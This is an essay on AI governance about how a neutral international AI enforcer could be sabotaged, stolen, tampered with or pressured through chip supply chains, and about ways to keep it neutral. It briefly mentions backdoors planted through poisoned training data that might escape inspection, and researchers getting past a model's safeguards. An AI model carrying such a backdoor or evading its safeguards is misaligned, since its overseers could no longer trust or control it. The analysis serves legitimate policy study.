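A power that could not infiltrate the project might try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. It gives two reasons: no great power can safely let another gain such an advantage, and AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, whether by covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Each power holds back because it expects the others to intervene. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

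If rival powers can easily sabotage each other's AI projects, they could use the same methods against a neutral project in Geneva. This would also weaken the case for building a strong enforcer, because powers that can already stop each other's dangerous projects mainly need reliable information about them, which a detector could provide.

Even if a neutral builder said it was not seeking dominance, the powers could not be sure of that, especially if its system was meant to be strong enough to disarm them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that states might sabotage a project because they fear that its AI will escape human control. The builder's neutrality would not ease that fear.

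A small host such as Switzerland could respond to an attack by expelling diplomats, freezing assets and publishing its evidence. The threat of these penalties might deter a government that wanted only a minor advantage, but would be unlikely to deter one that thought its survival was at stake. The host would also have to prove who was responsible, which the UN could not do after the break-in of 2019.

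The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel showed that data centres can become military targets. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's sites. The strikes disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026).

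Neither country was neutral in the way Switzerland is. Both had American forces on their territory, which gave Iran a reason unrelated to AI to attack them. But those forces did not deter the strikes, and a neutral state would not have them. International approval offers little protection either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though the IAEA was inspecting it. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but the reactor had already been destroyed.

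A power might also seize the project to keep a rival from doing so. In May 1940 Britain invaded Iceland, which was neutral and no threat to anyone, because it feared Germany would take the island first. Both powers could have the same motive to seize an enforcer near completion. The builder could keep the weights encrypted and destroy the keys when troops arrived, so that the invaders would get only the chips. But the world would then lose its enforcer unless a copy existed elsewhere.

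Keeping copies of the weights at more sites protects against destruction but gives thieves more chances. Suppose that in a serious crisis each site has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed and a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen, and that the sites' risks are independent. Going from one site to three would cut the chance of losing every copy from 20 percent to 0.8 percent, but raise the chance of at least one theft from 5 percent to 14 percent. A detector based on open weights should therefore have several sites, because theft would do little harm. The choice would be much harder for a stronger enforcer, because the theft of its weights would do more harm.

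The powers' shared interest in the project would protect it to some extent. Each would sign the agreement only if it valued the other side's restraint more than its own freedom of action. As long as that remained true, each would lose by destroying the enforcer and would have reason to warn the builder about the other's plans. A strike would also lead the other side to assume that the attacker was about to break the agreement.

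This protection is weakest when the enforcer matters most. If a power made a breakthrough and no longer wanted to be bound, the enforcer would be an obstacle, and the power would prefer quiet tampering to a missile because tampering would give no warning. The shared interest therefore protects the enforcer's buildings better than its software. That interest also depends on the powers being fairly evenly matched, because a power that expected to win a race outright would gain little from its rival's restraint.

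### Could openness replace secrecy?

A builder that cannot keep secrets could instead publish its data, code and weights, as the Apertus team does, and let both powers inspect everything. Spies would then have little to steal, and neither power would need to worry that the other had stolen a copy first. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public.

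Openness would also help guard against tampering. The builder could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Both powers could then check that the enforcer was running the version they had inspected. Researchers from many countries could also look for faults and might find some the builder had missed.

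But a fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the weights since they were approved. If somebody had poisoned the training data earlier, the approved version would contain the resulting backdoor, and inspectors might not find it. Publication also doesn't protect the machines that run the enforcer. A saboteur could feed the enforcer false data or cut its power without changing the weights.

Publishing the weights of an enforcer that has to fight would defeat its purpose, because every government and criminal group would get a system built to break into defended networks. The state it was meant to stop could practise against its own copy and run that copy on more chips than the enforcer had. Sharing the weights with only the two powers would keep them from criminals for a while, but would still give the enforcer's opponents their own copies.

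A detector that checks declared data centres could be almost completely open, because its random checks only need to be unpredictable. The builder could generate a secret random number to choose which jobs to check, publish the number's cryptographic fingerprint before a data centre's owner submits the records, and reveal the number after the checks. Anyone could then confirm that the number had determined the choice and that the builder had not changed it to spare one side. The builder would have to keep only that number secret, and only briefly, but it would also need to stop a power from influencing how the number was generated.

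Searching for hidden projects requires more secrecy. Publishing an informant's reports would put him in danger, and a state that could run the detector on its own customs records would learn which patterns to avoid. The builder could publish the general method and the underlying model but withhold its sources and current leads. Both powers would then have to trust the builder with those secrets. They would risk much less than with a fighting enforcer, because stolen leads would reveal where the detector was looking but would not give the thief a weapon.

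## How a supplier gains influence over a builder

A power does not have to steal, rig or bomb an enforcer if it can influence the people who run it. The CIA controlled Crypto AG by secretly owning it, but a supplier can gain some control over a builder just by selling it things it can't get elsewhere. The argument goes like this:

1. A builder needs inputs that only a few suppliers can provide.
2. Those suppliers, or the governments that regulate them, can withhold the inputs.
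3. Those governments care what the enforcer reports, because it may accuse them.
4. The builder knows this when it decides what to report.
5. It will therefore sometimes be more lenient with a supplier's government than with others, perhaps without anyone having made a threat.

Even an honest builder might do this. Suppose it has found a minor breach by the government that licenses its chips. It will keep quiet if

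V < q × F

where V is the value of reporting the breach, q is the probability that the government would respond by cutting off supplies, and F is the value of the future detection work the builder would then lose. If V is 10, q is 10 percent and F is 200, the expected loss is 20, so the builder says nothing, although the government would probably have let the report pass. It would still report a breach worth 100. It would also report the minor breach if the culprit supplied nothing, because q would be zero. I have made these numbers up, but nobody in the example is corrupt. The builder keeps quiet so that it can go on catching worse breaches.

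Outsiders could hardly detect such leniency, because the builder's files would show only that someone had judged the evidence too weak, which is often the right decision.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that governments gain this kind of power because networks of trade, finance and communication tend to form hubs. Many scholars had instead expected globalisation to make countries depend on one another more or less equally. Hubs form because newcomers join the service that most others already use, and because a large service can often operate more cheaply than a small one. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it against other countries. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage, which a government can have without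 cutting anyone off.

One of their examples is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they did not want to depend on a system owned by the bank that is now Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran against the wishes of European governments and warned SWIFT that it could face penalties too. Although SWIFT was a cooperative based in Europe, it depended on access to the American financial system, and it suspended several Iranian banks.

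Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that one of them can deny it to others. Both effects could weaken an enforcer. An American cloud company that rented computers to the enforcer could see when it was unusually busy, and the American government might guess that an accusation was coming.

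A government can use a hub to influence other countries only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could spy on internet traffic but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off. The United States does have such institutions for AI, because its export-control laws cover chips and, as it showed in 2026, models.

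| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments that could stop supply |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Manufacture of AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| Fast memory for those chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |
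| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |

The United States appears in every row partly because it claims authority over many foreign products that contain American parts or are made with American technology. A builder cannot avoid this authority by making more of the system itself. If it trains its own model instead of renting one, it needs chips. If it designs its own chips, it needs TSMC to make them, and if it built a factory, it would need ASML's machines. Chinese companies offer chips and models, but buying those would give the Chinese government the same kind of influence.

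### What a builder keeps after a cutoff

A builder's chips keep working after a supplier stops selling to it, but the supplier can cut off new chips, spare parts, software updates and rented services. Onvista's *USA schließen KI-Chip-Schlupfloch für China* (2026) reports that when the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026, it did not make data centres stop running or servicing the chips they already had. An industry insider thought that hundreds of thousands of chips might have reached those subsidiaries. The United States could have banned the servicing, but if it let its main rival keep running those chips, it would probably let a neutral builder keep running its own.

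But a builder that keeps all its chips can still fall behind. Suppose that the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year and that the builder starts level with the leader. After a cutoff of t years,

builder's compute ÷ leader's compute = 5^(−t)

which is 45 percent after six months, a fifth after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. If 5 percent of the builder's chips also failed each year without replacement, it would have 19 percent of the leader's compute after one year instead of 20. Nearly all of the loss comes from the leader's growth.

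A detector that only checks declared data centres would be affected much less. At the same failure rate, about 8,100 of 10,000 chips would still work after four years. That could be enough to keep repeating randomly chosen pieces of work, provided the pieces did not grow along with the training runs. Losing software updates would be a more urgent problem, because without security fixes the detector would become easier to break into every month, and its most likely attackers have frontier AI.

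A builder that rents its chips has none of its own to use if the cloud company closes its account. It would lose access the same day, and it could lose access to a closed model just as quickly.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive three days later to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the directive the first export control aimed at specific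 AI models.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. An American official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Foreign customers lost access to the models because of a dispute they had no part in.

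An enforcer's staff would mostly be foreign nationals. Under the order, an American engineer in Geneva could in principle have kept using Fable 5 while a Swiss colleague in the same office could not. The National Law Review warned that such controls can also cover software that sends requests to a model in the background. A builder might therefore depend on an American model through a contractor's tools without realising it.

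Americans also got access back first. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. An enforcer that relied on Fable 5 would have been unable to operate for more than two weeks, long enough for a state to move chips out of a building it expected inspectors to visit.

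In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also offered officials earlier access to new models, dedicated teams and a large allocation of computing power. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had reasons to appease the administration, including a planned share sale and the risk that the government would switch its models off again.

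Anthropic might have made some of these promises anyway. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. But it had refused earlier requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and it offered to cooperate more closely only after the order. A small neutral builder would probably find it harder to resist a cutoff than Anthropic, which is worth nearly $1 trillion.

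### Switzerland and the American chip rules

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that grouped countries by how many AI chips they could buy. Eighteen countries could buy without limit, but Switzerland was among about 120 that would face a cap. *Weniger KI-Chips für die Schweiz* (Pape, 2025) put the cap at 50,000 chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* put it at about 16,500 of the newest chips for 2025 to 2027, citing CH++, a Swiss association that promotes science and technology. The two figures probably describe the same limit, which was set in units of computing power and equals about 50,000 H100s by Swissinfo's conversion.

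A cap of that size would rule out a frontier laboratory, because Leicht's would need about 180 times as many of the newest chips. It would barely allow a detector with 10,000 chips. CH++ thought Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 percent of the quota, leaving about 6,600 chips for everybody else.

Washington did not say why it had left Switzerland out. Neutrality alone cannot explain it. The rule also capped Austria, another permanently neutral state, but Ireland, which is outside NATO, was among the 18, and Poland, a NATO member, was not. A neutral state that does not know why a supplier distrusts it can only guess how to win its trust.

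The Swiss response resembles the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. Economics minister Guy Parmelin said he aimed to get Switzerland into the favoured group, according to SRF's *USA schliesst Schweiz von unbegrenztem KI-Chip-Zugang aus*. Olga Baranova, the head of CH++, said it was up to Switzerland to prove its reliability and give the United States additional guarantees, though the American government had not publicly asked for any. There is no sign that Switzerland changed its foreign policy as a result, but the dispute lasted only four months and concerned chips for companies and universities. If an enforcer were at stake, the simplest way to look reliable would be to avoid embarrassing Washington.

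The rule also offered more chips in exchange for more supervision. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one of the rule's aims as giving access to those willing to accept certain safety and security conditions. An approved operator in a capped country could have obtained the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than six times the basic quota, if it met strict security and reporting requirements. To get those chips, the builder of an enforcer would have had to open its data centres to one of the powers the enforcer was supposed to inspect.

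The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Quartz (2026), so the Swiss cap never took effect. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that older controls still require a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in a third country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department added an interim rule that requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and restricts remote access to chips abroad, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

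The rule could affect a Swiss builder even though Switzerland is not one of the five countries. It is meant to stop Chinese users from reaching American chips through data centres in third countries. A builder might therefore need the US government's permission before letting Chinese engineers inspect its system by running tests on its chips. Without those tests, the Chinese government would have less reason to trust the system.

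The favoured group can also change quickly. Norway was one of the 18 countries in 2025, but it was on an earlier reported list of countries that the 2026 rule would restrict, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Singapore responded to the new rule much as Switzerland had in 2025. Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei* reported that Singapore's ministries said they were talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

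A supplier's influence is probably greatest when the builder has to replace its machines. In early 2025 the Swiss supercomputing centre had enough chips for the time being, but its associate director told Swissinfo that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. A builder with ageing chips and an order waiting for approval would have good reason to postpone an accusation that might offend the supplier.

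### G42 chooses a side

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It used to work with both Chinese and American suppliers. American officials feared it might pass technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The following month the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42. By February 2024 the company's investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

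G42 was then rewarded with investment and access to chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and Microsoft's president joined its board. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is more than three times as many chips as Alps has, and each is considerably more powerful.

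G42's case shows that a supplier can get a company to distance itself from the supplier's rival before any embargo begins. But G42 also had a commercial reason to switch, since American chips were better and it wanted many of them. And giving up suppliers and investments, as G42 did, is not the same as biasing a judgement. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the two AI superpowers among four strategies open to middle powers. The builder of a neutral enforcer cannot align with one power without losing the other's trust.

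### Leicht's coercion shield

A builder and its allies might be able to threaten the supplier in return. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" for his middle-power laboratory. If Washington stopped the laboratory from buying chips, the coalition behind it would withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia depends directly on these, so he expects the company to lobby Washington on the laboratory's behalf. The coalition would ask only that the United States keep allowing sales.

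Such threats can work. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In the truce that followed, the United States eased some of its own restrictions, including those on chip-design software. But China is a great power and was defending its own supplies, whereas a neutral builder would have to persuade others to take risks on its behalf.

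The Netherlands has so far used its control over ASML's exports mostly as Washington wanted. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the company's most advanced type, to China. In 2023 it agreed to restrict exports of some older machines as well, and it partly revoked a licence for these shortly before the restrictions took full effect in January 2024. If the Dutch withheld machines from American customers, Washington could stop ASML from building more EUV machines by blocking exports of their light source, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence.

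Withholding ASML's machines would also be slow to protect the builder. A new EUV machine takes months to install and adjust, and chip factories can keep using the ones they have. American companies would therefore still have plenty of chips for a while after deliveries stopped, whereas the builder would lose its supply of new chips at once. ASML could increase the pressure by refusing to service installed machines. But most of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, which would suffer first, and the builder's own chips come from the same factories.

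The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that bargaining power depends on what each side can do without the other. She was writing about European factories that adopt American models, but the same holds for chips. The United States could manage for some time without new Dutch machines, but a builder trying to match the frontier would soon need new chips. Caffarra also thinks long-term contracts almost never hold as circumstances change, so a promise of supply would not reassure a builder much.

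Leicht himself calls the shield a highly risky bet. It would use up leverage that the coalition might want for other purposes, and Washington could offer individual members data centres or exemptions in return for leaving. If the shield held, the builder would depend on the Dutch government for its chips and would have a reason to treat it leniently too.

### The suppliers' wish to sell

Chip companies want customers, which gives a builder some protection. Leicht thinks this desire for customers is the main unofficial reason the United States has let some advanced chips go to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. If Nvidia can sell powerful chips to America's main rival, it should also be able to sell them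 to a neutral state such as Switzerland.

But Nvidia's influence has limits. It lobbied against restrictions on remote access, but the US government imposed them in November 2026, four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Press reports had linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that denies diverting chips to China. A builder that relied on Nvidia's influence in Washington could have lost much of that protection within a few weeks because of a scandal in which the builder had no part.

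US officials also disagree about how tightly to restrict AI chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had held back tougher controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. President Trump replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China. Sales to a neutral builder might likewise depend on which department prevails or whether a summit is approaching.

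An enforcer would also be a small customer. The hardware for a detector with 10,000 chips would cost about $1 billion, including the data centre, while Megaspeed spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips in two years. Nvidia would be unlikely to risk its relations with the US government over such an order. An enforcer that had to keep up with the frontier would buy far more, but the US government would also be much more worried about it.

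### The International Criminal Court under sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has continued to defy the United States while depending on American technology. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump authorised sanctions against its officials in February 2025, and the prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first to be listed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that British banks had blocked his accounts.

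Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the official's "disconnection". The official could have lost his email while the rest of the court kept its service. Microsoft did not make clear who had decided to disconnect him. The sanction disrupted the work of the court's most important investigator, even though it was not aimed at the court's computers. American companies face heavy penalties for serving people on the sanctions list, so they have good reason to be cautious.

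By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 of the International Criminal Court's judges and prosecutors, but the court did not give way. In July 2025 its judges refused to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu and issued warrants for two Taliban leaders. In October they convicted a Sudanese militia leader of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court also decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product. An institution can evidently depend on a supplier for important services without obeying the supplier's government.

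Some of the court's protections could also protect an enforcer. The court's judges serve a single nine-year term, so they do not need support for reappointment. The United States organised a vote to dismiss Bustani from the OPCW, but it is not a member of the court and could not do the same to the judges. Other governments fund the court. It also publishes the reasons for its rulings, so a sudden change of attitude towards Israel would be easy to notice.

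But the court could replace what it lost. Its judges mainly need documents, witnesses and time, and many companies can provide email. An enforcer that lost access to advanced chips would have no comparable supplier to turn to, except possibly in China. If it had to match the frontier, it would fall further behind every month, and its staff could become unable to do their job even if they were as brave as the judges.

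A decision Khan made in 2021 is harder to interpret. In 2020 the first Trump administration had sanctioned his predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation in Afghanistan that covered alleged crimes by American forces. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and give the alleged American crimes lower priority. He cited limited resources and the scale of the two groups' crimes.

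Those were reasonable grounds, and a prosecutor under no pressure might have made the same choice. Human rights groups nevertheless suspected that American hostility had influenced him. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had, because that depends on what he would have done without the American sanctions. Beijing would face the same uncertainty each time an enforcer that ran on American chips decided not to pursue a case against the United States.

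## Arrangements meant to keep a dependent builder neutral

The International Criminal Court withstood American sanctions partly because its work needs little that only American companies sell. A neutral state or secretariat might reduce its own dependence on those companies by taking on less of the work of building a frontier AI system. A neutral builder's work consists of four jobs, which different organisations could do.

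### Building, hosting, operating and inspecting

The builder trains the model and writes the software around it. The host provides land, electricity, police and courts. The operator runs the finished system every day, decides which leads to follow and reports what it finds. The inspector checks that the system is what the builder and operator claim, for example by testing the model and comparing the weights in use with the approved ones.

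The figures in the table are rough. Those for hosting and operating assume a detector with 10,000 chips.

| Job | Compute | People | Security | Small neutral state | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier system | Millions of chips | 3,000, many from leading laboratories | RAND's highest level | No | No |
| Build a detector from open weights | Up to 10,000 chips | A few hundred | Mainly against tampering | Yes | Yes, with its own pay scale |
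| Host a detector | 18 megawatts of electricity | Guards, technicians, spy-catchers | Strong physical protection | Yes | No, it has no territory |
| Operate a detector | 10,000 chips | A few hundred | Secrecy for leads and informants | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the enforcer | Perhaps a few hundred chips | Dozens of specialists | Access to the weights without a chance to copy them | Partly | Partly |

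A small state could do nearly all the work a detector requires, and a secretariat could do the same except host it. Neither could build an enforcer, a system strong enough to fight, though a state might host one built by others. Either could inspect an enforcer only partly, because the inspector's tests might miss a backdoor.

The jobs that need the fewest supplies give a neutral the least control over what the enforcer concludes. A host can cut off the electricity, but it cannot tell whether the model overlooks one country's chips. An operator chooses whom to investigate but has to use the model it was given. A neutral that lets others build the model avoids much of the influence they would have as its suppliers, but everyone then has to trust the model they build.

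### Two suppliers and one verdict

Suppose that rivals A and B each supply half of a detector's chips and that either can stop the whole system, because the software needs both halves. The operator finds evidence that A is running an undeclared data centre. It shows A the evidence first, so that A can answer it, and B knows nothing yet. A can accept the penalty or stop the system. If it cares only about its own advantage, it will stop the system if

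S + g × T > L

where S is the cost of the penalty it would escape, g is what it gains from each month of unwatched cheating, T is the number of months before B notices, and L is what it loses once B responds. L would consist mainly of B's restraint, since B would no longer feel bound by the agreement.

Suppose S is 20, g is 10 and L is 60. If B would see the cut-off at once, T is zero and A accepts the penalty, because 20 is less than 60. Stopping the system would amount to publicly leaving the agreement.

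A silent cut-off changes the result. A could send a faulty software update, or make its chips return slightly wrong answers, so that the case against it fails. B would see no violations reported, just as it would if A were obeying the rules. If B took six months to notice, A would sabotage the system, because 20 + 10 × 6 = 80 is more than 60.

The operator could make it harder for a breach to go unreported by publishing a signed status report every minute and letting A and B stage fake breaches as tests. If a fault made the detector miss half of all breaches, ten tests would have a 99.9 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.5^10). If it missed only 5 percent, the chance would fall to 40 percent. A fault that affected only data centres on A's territory might go unnoticed, because B could hardly stage a breach there without A's help.

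Making a cut-off visible to everyone deters it only up to a point. If A faced a penalty of 70, it would stop the system publicly. The two powers may also have different limits. Suppose B expects to win the AI race and would lose only 25 if the agreement collapsed. The enforcer could then impose a penalty of 50 on A but not on B. The power that needed the agreement more would live under stricter rules, even if the enforcer's staff were perfectly fair.

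With both powers as suppliers, the staff would also have a reason to overlook minor breaches by either one. Overlooking both sides' breaches would be impartial, but it would make the enforcer weak.

Mutual dependence protects neutrality only while each power would notice a cut-off quickly and lose more from it than from any penalty it might face. Otherwise each power has a veto, much as the United States and China do in the Security Council.

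### Buying from both rivals

A builder could remove the veto by making each half of the system large enough to do all the work. That would take 20,000 chips, which at Leicht's prices would cost about $2 billion instead of $1 billion. If A withdrew its half, B's half would keep running, but the enforcer would then run entirely on B's chips, and A could claim that B had rigged any finding against it. To guard against this, the operator could run every check on both halves while both were working and give each power a sealed copy of the results. A would then have to explain why its own chips had produced the same result.

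A neutral builder would have difficulty balancing its chip supply between the United States and China. Chinese chips are slower, so equal numbers would not provide equal computing power, and the two kinds need different software. Either government might also object to the other's equipment. G42 once worked with both sides but gave up its Chinese hardware under American pressure. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the American licensing rule of November 2026 exempts companies headquartered in the United States, but a neutral builder could not be headquartered there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, so a builder that bought from both countries could face restrictions from both.

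The arrangement would supply enough compute for a detector, and each power might also lend engineers. Security would be harder because both powers would have equipment, and perhaps staff, inside the building. The arrangement would stop a single supplier from gaining all the influence, but either power could still damage the system.

### A bloc of middle powers

A coalition of middle powers would need less help than a small state because it could raise more money, recruit from more countries and call on several intelligence services. But it would have its own interests. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a joint project meant to strengthen its members' armed forces and industries, and to turn the members from "rule-takers" into "rule-makers" in negotiations over AI.

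Such a bloc is a third party to the contest, with its own interests. If its enforcer caught the United States cheating during a tariff dispute, the bloc could delay the accusation in return for lower tariffs, and do the same to China the following year. It would favour neither power over the other, yet both would have reason to distrust it. If it also built a frontier system, they would want somebody to police the bloc.

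The blueprint argues in the bloc's favour that countries with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from others. Those differences might also make it harder for them to agree on a biased verdict and keep it secret. That would help against biases that only some members hold, but not against those that most of them share as American allies.

The bloc would also depend on its suppliers. The blueprint advises members to minimise their use of computers that are foreign-owned or outside their territory, because a provider could steal data or manipulate a model's behaviour. But it would let the project start by renting computers. That would be a bad time for an enforcer to take the risk, since a backdoor planted in early training could survive in later versions.

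A middle-power bloc would therefore solve most of the funding problem and some of the staffing and security problems. It would not be neutral, and it would still need American chips unless something like Leicht's coercion shield worked.

### Rivals build and neutrals hold the keys

The two powers already have the chips and engineers, so they could build the enforcer together while neutrals hosted it, supplied some of its staff and inspected it. Neutrals could also hold part of the key that unlocks its weights.

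Cryptographers can split a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it together, while fewer learn nothing about it. If any two holders should be able to rebuild the key, it can be set as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key, but one holder alone cannot work it out because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

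Suppose A, B and a neutral state each hold one share. If starting the system takes all three shares, any holder can block it. If two are enough, B and the neutral state can run it against A's wishes, so A will care a great deal about who the neutral state is. Adding neutrals makes it less important to trust any one of them. Suppose instead that there are seven shares, five of them held by different neutrals, and that any five can start the system. A could then block it only by winning over two neutrals, and B could run it against A's wishes only with the support of four.

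Splitting the key among several holders does not protect weights that are already in use. A chip has to work on unencrypted weights, so whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the weights once the holders have unlocked the system. A holder that later changes its mind can stop the enforcer only if the system regularly needs fresh permission to run.

Rivals have used a neutral key-holder before. In January 1981 Iran held 52 American hostages, the United States had frozen Iranian assets, and neither government wanted to give way first. The United States moved about $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money after confirming that the hostages had left Iran. But Algeria had to judge only one event, which everybody could see, while the key-holders of an enforcer would have to keep the system running for years, through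 disputes about what the evidence meant.

The same settlement created a tribunal in The Hague to decide claims between the two sides, with three judges chosen by each government and three from other countries. In 1984 two of the Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague, but the tribunal resumed its work and settled thousands of claims. The tribunal could pay successful American claimants from an account that began with $1 billion of Iranian money, so Iran could not block individual payments by withholding consent. Iran had agreed to keep the account topped up but stopped doing so in the 1990s.

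The powers could pay for an enforcer in advance in the same way. If 5 percent of a detector's chips fail each year, 2,000 spares would keep 10,000 chips running for about four years. The powers could also deposit the money for salaries and electricity. These reserves would protect a detector against a sudden cut-off, but not a system that had to match the frontier.

The record of neutral inspectors is less encouraging. After the Korean War, the United Nations Command chose Switzerland and Sweden for the commission that monitored the armistice, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Its inspectors were to monitor ports and other crossing points to check that neither side brought in more weapons. The commission often split two against two, and the United Nations Command ended inspections in the South in 1956, complaining that the North had obstructed inspections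 on its side. After Poland and Czechoslovakia abandoned communism, North Korea forced out their delegations in the 1990s. An agreement on AI would need inspectors whom both sides accepted, and a way to replace them if their governments changed sides.

A joint project would give the United States and China detailed knowledge of the enforcer, which would be tolerable only if the system were a detector. Building a frontier system together would also require the United States to share its best methods with China, though the two countries could avoid this by adapting an open-weight model.

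Joint building solves the problems of compute and people better than any arrangement that leaves the work to a neutral party. It does not solve security, because the most likely saboteurs would be among the builders. The neutrals would no longer have to buy the enforcer's chips, but either power could still refuse to continue, and the neutrals would probably lack the expertise to prove the system was honest.

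### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might manage advanced AI, sets out a more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat, the American-led satellite organisation. It describes the plan as work in progress and does not currently intend to take it further.

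The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join. Forethought presumes the United States would reject China as a founder, so China could join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and might pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

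| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The other founding members together | 15 percent |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23 percent |

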